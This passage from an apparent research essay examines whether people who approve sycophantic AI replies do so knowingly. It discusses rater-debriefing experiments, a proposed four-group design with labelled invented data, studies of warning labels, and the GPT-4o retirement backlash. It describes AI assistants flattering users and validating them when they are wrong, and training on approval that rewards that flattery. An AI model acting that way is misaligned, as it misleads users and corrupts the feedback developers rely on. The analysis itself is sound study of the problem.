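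Beliefs can also survive the loss of the evidence that produced them. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) ran two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told them they had succeeded or failed, then revealed that these results had been assigned at random before the task. The students' impressions of their own ability often persisted. In the second experiment, so did the impressions of observers who had watched the task and overheard the debriefing. A more detailed debriefing, which also explained why such impressions persist, generally removed the effect.

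Ruth could react in the same way. When she learns that the assistant praises every essay, its praise stops being evidence about hers. But while reading the praise, she may have thought of several reasons why her essay was persuasive, and she still has those. She would then still approve of the response, and her two ratings would match those of Tomas, who only wanted encouragement.

Greenspan and Loftus looked for a more effective debriefing. In their first experiment, 373 students watched a video of a theft, and most then answered leading questions that suggested false details, such as that the thief had taken a camera instead of a wallet. A week after an ordinary debriefing, some still believed the false details. In a second experiment with 439 people, a debriefing that named and described the false information eliminated its effect. A disclosure should therefore identify the claim that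 was wrong, since a general statement like "Some of the advice you read was inaccurate" probably leaves raters only partly informed.

### A design with four groups

None of the shopping, book-choice and hidden-aim studies randomly assigned anyone to rate again without new facts. In the shopping study, people who left without buying learned nothing new, but they chose to leave, so they can't serve as a control group for the buyers.

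To fill this gap, researchers could collect first ratings and randomly assign everyone who approved to four groups. After the same delay, all four groups would see the same response again and answer the same question. The table uses the praise for the weak essay as its example.

| Group | What raters learn before the second rating | What the group helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| No new facts | Nothing | Random changes, growing strictness, effects of being asked twice |
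| Irrelevant fact | The library will be closed this weekend | Bad mood, or a sense that the answer ought to change |
| Favourable fact | The teacher liked the introduction | Suspicion of any disclosure, whatever its content |
| Relevant fact | The argument is circular and the teacher would fail the essay | The effect of the fact itself, along with everything above |

As with any disclosure, the researchers should use true facts and choose them before seeing any ratings. The messages should be similar in length and come from the same person. The irrelevant fact should be mildly unwelcome, or the researchers won't be able to tell whether bad news alone makes people withdraw their approval.

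Let $W_F$ be the withdrawal rate in the group that learned the relevant fact and $W_0$ the rate in the group that learned nothing. The estimated effect of disclosure is

$$\hat{\Delta} = W_F - W_0.$$

Subtracting $W_0$ removes the changes that would have happened anyway, but not reactions to bad news. If the irrelevant fact also raises withdrawal, subtracting the withdrawal rate of the group told that fact gives a stricter estimate. The favourable fact should leave withdrawal the same or lower it. If it raises withdrawal, raters are probably reacting to being told something, regardless of its content.

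The subtraction doesn't remove every bias. Loyalty and perseverance lower $W_F$ itself. To look for them, the researchers could add people who learn the relevant fact before giving any rating, and give the same fact to the people who disapproved at first. If those who knew from the start approve much less often than everyone else does at the second rating, the first rating probably kept some people from changing their minds. Outcome bias also remains when the relevant fact is an unlucky result, so the researchers then need to compare raters who received equally good advice but had different luck.

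### An invented example

Suppose 800 raters approve the praise, and the researchers put 200 in each group. All of these numbers are invented.

| Group | Withdrew approval | Withdrawal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No new facts | 30 of 200 | 15% |
| Irrelevant fact | 36 of 200 | 18% |
| Favourable fact | 22 of 200 | 11% |
| Relevant fact | 84 of 200 | 42% |

The estimate is $42 - 15 = 27$ percentage points. With $n$ raters in each group, its standard error is

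$$\sqrt{\frac{W_F(1-W_F)}{n} + \frac{W_0(1-W_0)}{n}} \approx 4.3 \text{ points},$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 35 points. Subtracting the irrelevant-fact group's rate instead gives 24 points. The 3-point difference between the irrelevant fact and no new facts could easily be chance.

The estimated effect depends heavily on the control group. If the raters had been as changeable as the ten people who repeated their comparisons after three days, $W_0$ might have been 32%. Subtracting that from the same 42% would give an effect of only 10 points, with an interval from about 1 to 19.

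We also can't say which raters the fact affected. Of the 84 who withdrew their approval after learning it, we would expect about 30 to have withdrawn anyway, but the data don't identify them. The estimate of 30 assumes that the fact never persuades anyone to keep an approval they would otherwise have withdrawn. If it sometimes does, the fact could be responsible for anywhere from 54 to all 84 of the withdrawals, so the chance that it made the difference for a rater picked at random from the 84 is between 64% and 100%. For a rater who changes their mind at random, there may be no definite answer to what they would have done without the fact.

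The 116 raters who kept their approval are just as mixed. Some didn't believe the teacher, some were sticking to their first answer, and some believed the teacher and liked the praise anyway. A simple way to start telling them apart would be to ask each rater whether they thought the essay would pass.

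## Raters who know they are being agreed with and like it

Of the 116 raters who kept their approval in the invented experiment, some would say that the essay will fail but they like the reply anyway. They have a knowing preference for agreement, meaning that they approve a response while aware that it agrees for agreement's sake. By the informed-endorsement test, the reply did not fool them. That seems right for Tomas, who knew all along that the essay was weak. It is less obviously right for someone who hears that the assistant flatters everybody, accepts this, and still believes what it told them.

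### What people choose, and what they know when choosing

Several recent experiments have found that people like agreeable assistants, but few of them show whether those people knew the assistants were being agreeable.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three versions of GPT-4o, shown on screen as Models A, B and C. One agreed with the user, one stayed impartial and one challenged them. Of the participants, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic model, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

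People who picked the model instructed to agree were especially likely to say that it understood them best. They were about as likely as everyone else to say that their chosen model gave the most useful advice. Some of them may have wanted company more than advice, as Tomas did. But nobody told them that one model had instructions to agree, so we can't say they knowingly preferred agreement. The impartial model was also at a disadvantage because the software removed validating language from its replies, perhaps including some that a tactful friend would have kept.

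People can also dislike an assistant that disagrees with them even if they don't want false answers. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with GPT-5.4-mini. Some talked to the ordinary model, and others to versions told to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. On a five-point scale, the objective version scored 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47, although the objective version had been told to stay respectful. Participants were also less satisfied with the objective version than with any of the others.

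In a separate test, a user kept pressing each version to accept a wrong answer. The objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Naveed and Fain warn against concluding that people knowingly preferred wrong answers, since accuracy and approval were measured in different tasks. Their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so participants may have objected to how the objective version disagreed. The ordinary model already agreed with users a great deal, and the two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher, perhaps because people want only so much agreement.

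In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants' stated likelihood of using the AI again was 13% higher if it had taken their side in a conflict. However, the comparison was with an AI that treated their conduct as wrong. Many participants also don't seem to have recognised the sycophancy, since they described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other group described theirs.

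This experiment could easily have included the informed-endorsement test. At the end, the researchers told all participants whether their AI had instructions to agree or disagree, and explained that its stance was not a real judgement, but they report no ratings after this debriefing. They suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy. A second rating on the same screen would have tested this.

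### A warning above the conversation

In a later experiment, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) told some people about the sycophancy in advance. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated their actions as justified. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

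The plain AI notice made no detectable difference. The table shows the effects of the two warnings compared with no label, in standard deviations with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Wish to use it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
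| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

The effects in the first four rows were statistically significant, and those in the last two were not. Neither warning made people feel less understood or cared for.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI without reducing its influence on them. The evidence that its influence wasn't reduced is weaker than this suggests. People's belief that they were in the right dropped by 0.09 and perceived objectivity by 0.11, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat effects of 0.15 or more as meaningful, and to accept that a warning did nothing useful only if the interval excluded an improvement of that size. Of the four results in the last two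 rows, only the effect of the longer warning on repair intentions meets that standard. The warnings clearly didn't do much, but they may have reduced the AI's influence slightly.

The experiment also doesn't show how many people approved knowingly, because it compared groups that saw different banners and nobody rated the same reply before and after learning something about it. Some participants may have ignored the banner, as many book shoppers seem to have ignored the "Sponsored" labels. Someone can also know that a chatbot may agree with them when they are wrong without realizing that they are wrong. To realize that, these participants might have needed the other person's side of the quarrel, which the chatbot didn't have either.

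### Flattery that people see through

Advertising research offers a clearer case of people who recognise flattery. In 2010, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta published experiments in which students read a leaflet in which a fictional department store praised their taste in clothes. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognised that the leaflet was flattering them to sell them something.

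According to a summary from HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Chan and Sengupta worked, participants who had only five seconds to answer each question rated the store much more favourably than those who could take their time. Chan and Sengupta concluded that people kept their immediate, favourable reaction to the compliment even after forming a considered opinion that discounted it.

In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store that hadn't flattered them. Of those who chose right after reading the leaflet, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. Chan and Sengupta attribute the difference to the discounting having faded while the pleasant reaction lasted. The samples may have been small, since HKUST mentions 55 students in one of the studies. If the coupon experiment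 was about that size, a 95% interval for the 26-point difference would run from roughly 2 to 50 points.

If this carries over to AI, Tomas's thumbs-up may depend on how quickly he clicks. A fast click after disclosure could reflect his pleasure at being praised, and a slow one his opinion of an assistant that praises everybody. Neither would show that the praise had fooled him about the essay. Researchers who want his considered verdict should give him time and perhaps ask him to explain it in a sentence, although explanations are unreliable too.

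Chan and Sengupta also found that flattery had less effect on people who had first written about one of their own good qualities. So people may like flattery partly because they need reassurance, which they can also get in other ways. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* instead uses the research to advise sales staff to compliment even customers they barely know.

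### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

A public example came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and then restored GPT-4o after subscribers objected. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o for good, 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people.

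These users weren't necessarily informed endorsers, even though OpenAI had publicly described GPT-4o's sycophancy months earlier. The company had withdrawn the worst version in April, so they weren't asking for that one. Missing a warm style is also different from wanting unwarranted agreement, though some users came close to saying they wanted such agreement. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, subscribers described a supportive or even complimentary style as part of the appeal.

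Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. That person might well still prefer the model after learning everything about how it worked. Fortune quotes another user, who wrote that most models just say "I love you" but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". This user seems to accept that chatbots say such things without meaning them, but to make an exception for GPT-4o. A single post is too little evidence to judge either case, but the two users could give the same rating for very different reasons.

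### Three approvals that survive

Suppose two more classmates, Oskar and Helen, helped write the weak essay. They see the same praise as Tomas and give it a thumbs-up. A researcher then sends all three a message explaining that the assistant praises every essay and giving the teacher's verdict. All three keep their approval.

| Student | Opinion of the assistant | Opinion of the essay | Why they still approve |
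|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas | It praises everything | It is weak | He wanted encouragement |
| Oskar | It praises everything | It is good, and the teacher is too strict | He thinks he deserved the praise |
| Helen | It praises everything | She stopped reading before the verdict | She would rather not know tonight |

The researcher's data can't distinguish Tomas, Oskar and Helen, but strictly only Tomas has passed the informed-endorsement test. Oskar heard the teacher's verdict but didn't believe it, and Helen never read it, so neither gave an informed second rating. If a study reports that 58% of raters "endorsed the response when informed", some of those raters may likewise have disbelieved the information or not read it.

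Oskar's reaction to the first half of the message may be reasonable. Suppose he was 90% sure the essay was good and assumed, as Ruth did earlier, that an assistant praises 90% of good essays and 30% of bad ones. The praise should raise his confidence to about 96%. Learning that the assistant praises everything should lower it only back to 90%. A general warning can cancel the evidence the praise seemed to provide, but it can't correct a belief he held before he asked.

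This may explain part of the warning-label result. People who already thought they were in the right had little reason to change their minds on learning that the chatbot would have agreed with anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Researchers could test for this by asking each rater what percentage of the essays the assistant praises are good, and then how likely their own is to be good. If the students' average answers were 40% and 90%, most of them would be making an exception for themselves, and some would be wrong. In that case, showing Oskar exactly where his argument is circular would be a better disclosure than showing him the teacher's mark.

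Helen is a harder case because she has chosen not to know the verdict. The praise may have fooled her, but a researcher can't find out without telling her, and she may have good reasons for wanting a quiet evening.

Researchers could estimate how many people like Helen would change their minds. Suppose 200 approving raters agree in advance that they may have to read a disclosure. The researchers randomly choose 100 who must read it, and 42 of them withdraw their approval. The other 100 may skip it. Of these, 60 read it, and 24 of those readers withdraw their approval. The remaining 40 skip it and keep their approval. Since the two groups should be similar, about $42 - 24 = 18$ of the 40 who skipped it, or 45%, would have withdrawn their approval had they read it, ignoring random changes. Researchers who let raters skip the disclosure and counted all 76 who kept their approval as informed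 would miss those 18.

### Accepting the verdict

In Tomas's case, the simplest response is to accept that nobody fooled him and to treat any harm as a separate problem. A smoker who has read the warning on the packet can still get ill, and we can explain why without saying that anyone deceived him.

The praise may harm Tomas, who will fail if he hands in the essay. If thumbs-up like his train the assistant to keep giving such praise, it may also harm Ruth, who believes it. In personal conflicts, the AI's agreement may harm whoever was waiting for an apology. In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, impartial or challenging AI, or to none, for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those with the impartial one. The difference is small, and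 it doesn't depend on whether any of them misunderstood the AI.

Agreement isn't always harmful, either. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an ordinary language model was measurably sycophantic, yet talking to it made people's choices more accurate on questions with a correct answer. In Naveed and Fain's second study, 198 people revised emails after feedback from one of the four versions of the assistant. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but the finished emails were of similar quality. The task, a complaint about headphones, may have been too easy to show a difference, and agreement could do more harm to a student with a circular argument.

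The main objection to separating harm from deception is that people can come to treat comfort as evidence. *Position* (2026), which argues for designing language models around users' well-being, describes families who read the chat logs of relatives with delusions. The families found that their relatives had taken ordinary supportive language as part of the proof that the chatbot agreed with them. Suppose Tomas asks for encouragement every night for a year. He may never be mistaken about the assistant's motives, yet gradually come to think that his essays are good. He would then be in Ruth's position, even though a test on any of the early evenings would have found that the assistant hadn't fooled him.

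So far, there is little sign of this happening to most people. Over three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference between users of the sycophantic and impartial AIs in how certain they felt about their views or how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. Three weeks may be too short, and averages could hide a few people who are badly affected. Researchers who accept the verdict on Tomas should therefore ask him months later what he thinks of his essays and whether he still likes the praise.

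### Wanting to want it

Researchers could also ask whether Tomas endorses having this preference. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes people's immediate wants from their longer-term commitments. It connects those commitments to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 work on higher-order preferences, or preferences about which motives should guide us.

Tomas may be happy to be someone who enjoys a little undeserved praise at the end of a long day. Or he may like the praise and wish he didn't need it. In both cases he keeps his thumbs-up after hearing the teacher's verdict. But in the second, he rejects the preference behind it, so an assistant that keeps satisfying that preference isn't helping him much.

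Asking Tomas to choose how the assistant will reply in the future would probably reveal more than asking him in the abstract what he wants. One afternoon, before he has written anything, the researcher could ask him to pick how the assistant should respond to his essays for the next month. If he picks frank criticism and then asks for praise every night, his two preferences conflict. After withdrawing its April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to let users choose from several default personalities. Those choices could provide similar evidence if the company recorded when and why people switched.

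But disowning a preference is different from having been fooled. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes isn't mistaken about what is in them. Similarly, regretting his taste for praise doesn't make Tomas a victim of deception.

People may also give the answer they think they ought to give. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal situation, they valued emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI. Yet most of the people in the group's later experiment chose the AI that agreed with them. They may have failed to live up to their ideals, or the ideals may never have been what they wanted most. Asking them wouldn't settle the question, because they might again say what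 they think they should.

Higher-order endorsement is a good basis for deciding what to offer Tomas, and a poor one for deciding whether the assistant fooled him.

### Endorsement from a later point of view

Kanwal and Tran propose judging an AI system by how people look back on it. Let $\tau$ be the whole course of a person's interaction with the system up to time $T$, including what happened as a result, and let $\theta_T$ be the person's preferences at that time. The function $D(\tau; \theta_T)$ measures how dissatisfied they then are with what happened. It is high if they think that some readily available alternative would have been better. The system's behaviour is acceptable only if

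$$D(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the amount of dissatisfaction we are willing to tolerate. They call this constraint reflective endorsement.

For Tomas, the result depends on $T$. Suppose we measure dissatisfaction from 0 to 10 and tolerate up to 3. On the evening he reads the praise, his score is 0. On the morning he gets his failing mark, it is 7, because he now wishes the assistant had told him to rewrite the essay. Five years later it is 1, because he barely remembers the course. So the praise passes the test at first, fails it when he gets his mark, and passes again five years later. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their constraint depends on the chosen time, and mention averaging over a period or discounting later regret as alternatives. Either would give a single answer, but someone would still have to choose the period or the discount rate.

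Unlike the informed-endorsement test, this constraint lets the rater's standard change. Tomas's 7 out of 10 may mean only that he cares more about his grades in the morning than he did at midnight, so it isn't evidence that the praise fooled him. Asking Ruth later also doesn't help if she never hears the teacher's verdict.

A deeper problem arises if the assistant has influenced the person who looks back. In the three-week study, users felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic AI, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. In the coupon experiment, the flattering store became more popular after a delay. Someone who endorses flattery after months of it may have learned what is good for them, or may have got used to it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, raise the same worry about preferences that adapt to an addictive environment.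 They point out that preferences can change without becoming better informed, so full-information theories give no guidance on which to follow.

Kanwal and Tran try to deal with this by adding further constraints. One limits how far and how fast the system may move a person's preferences away from what they would have been under some baseline. For Tomas, the baseline might be a year with a human tutor. If a year with the assistant left him much less able to bear criticism than the tutor would have, the assistant would exceed its limit, however much he liked it by then. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign students to the assistant or a tutor and compare the groups. They would also have to justify the baseline, because a strict tutor and a gentle one could lead to opposite conclusions about the same assistant. Kanwal and Tran leave that choice open.

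Another of their constraints is that factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences should not be expected to grow. This would rule out an assistant that slowly convinced Tomas his essays were good. But it would permit one that left Oskar as overconfident as it found him, even though his later approval would still rest on a mistake.

### Asking about accuracy instead

A thumbs-up doesn't show what was good about the response. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people who rate AI outputs usually judge how good an output is of its kind, such as how well it follows instructions, rather than how good it is for them overall or all things considered. A reward model trained on these narrower judgements may be a reasonable guide in the context where people made them, but a bad one elsewhere.

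So a study could replace the thumbs-up with separate questions, such as whether the reply was accurate and whether it was encouraging. We might expect the following answers.

| Student | Encouraging? | Accurate, before the teacher's verdict? | Accurate, after it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tomas | Yes | No | No |
| Oskar | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone convinces him |
| Helen | Yes | Not sure | Still not sure |

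This separates Tomas from Ruth before anyone discloses anything. It also makes a withdrawal easier to interpret, because the standard is on the screen both times. Of the responses considered here, it takes the least effort and is probably the most useful.

It works less well if raters' enjoyment affects their opinion of the facts. The people who called a sycophantic AI "objective" had just spent a whole conversation hearing it take their side. Naveed and Fain's participants rated their trust in the objective assistant at 3.73 and in the ordinary one at 4.26, although the objective one was better at sticking to correct answers. People like Tomas, who know they are enjoying flattery, can answer the accuracy question well, but people like Ruth can't and still need the disclosure.

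Another objection is that the researcher chose the standard. The informed-endorsement test uses the rater's own standard, and Tomas never claimed that the praise was accurate. His "no" to the accuracy question doesn't cancel his "yes" to the other question, and the developer still has to decide how much each should count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe systems that learn a separate reward for each value and weight them according to the context, perhaps by letting the user select a mode. They consider this an intermediate solution. For an assistant that helps someone with everything over many years, they would instead rely on a shared idea of what a good assistant does.

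A good assistant might be able to help both Ruth and Tomas by telling them that the argument is circular, that this is a common mistake in a first draft, and that half an hour tomorrow should fix it. Ruth would learn what she needed to know, and Tomas would get some encouragement. If Tomas then complained that he had wanted to hear that the essay was persuasive, he would be asking for something narrower than encouragement, and the developer would better understand what his thumbs-up had meant.

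### The misled developer

Tomas knows what he approved and why, so perhaps the person fooled is a developer who mistakenly counts his thumbs-up as a sign of accuracy.

Suppose 60% of an assistant's replies are accurate. Raters who care about accuracy approve 90% of the accurate replies and 20% of the inaccurate ones. Raters who want comfort approve 90% of both. If everyone cares about accuracy, a reply with a thumbs-up has an 87% chance of being accurate. If half of the raters want comfort, the chance is

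$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.55} \approx 71\%,$$

where 0.55 is the average of 20% and 90%. If they all want comfort, it is 60%, the same as for a reply that nobody rated. A developer who assumes the first situation when the last is true will be far too confident in the approved replies, although the comfort-seeking raters have not been mistaken about anything.

OpenAI's decision to launch the April 2025 update resembles this case. The company had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' positive signals. It later called this "the wrong call" and accepted that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. We can apply the informed-endorsement test to OpenAI itself,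 which approved the model, learned more about what users' approval had measured, and then withdrew its own approval. The users who tried the model may have included people like Ruth, people like Tomas, or both.

The developer can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount for flattery, because the preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured varied between datasets and kinds of claim. They say it also depends on how open the user is to correction.

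Blaming the developer's interpretation explains how sycophancy can spread without anyone deceiving a user, but it doesn't account for Oskar, whose mistake about his essay is the same whether or not a developer ever sees his rating. It also assumes that developers are mistaken, and some may not be. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* argues that companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it keeps people coming back. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found little evidence that market forces or users' choices push AI towards more distorting forms of sycophancy, so the incentive to keep it may be weaker than many people fear. But a company that knows its users are clicking on flattery, and trains on those clicks because flattered users renew their subscriptions, hasn't misread anything. Telling the company what the clicks mean would not change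 its approval of the model, just as the teacher's verdict didn't change Tomas's approval of the praise.
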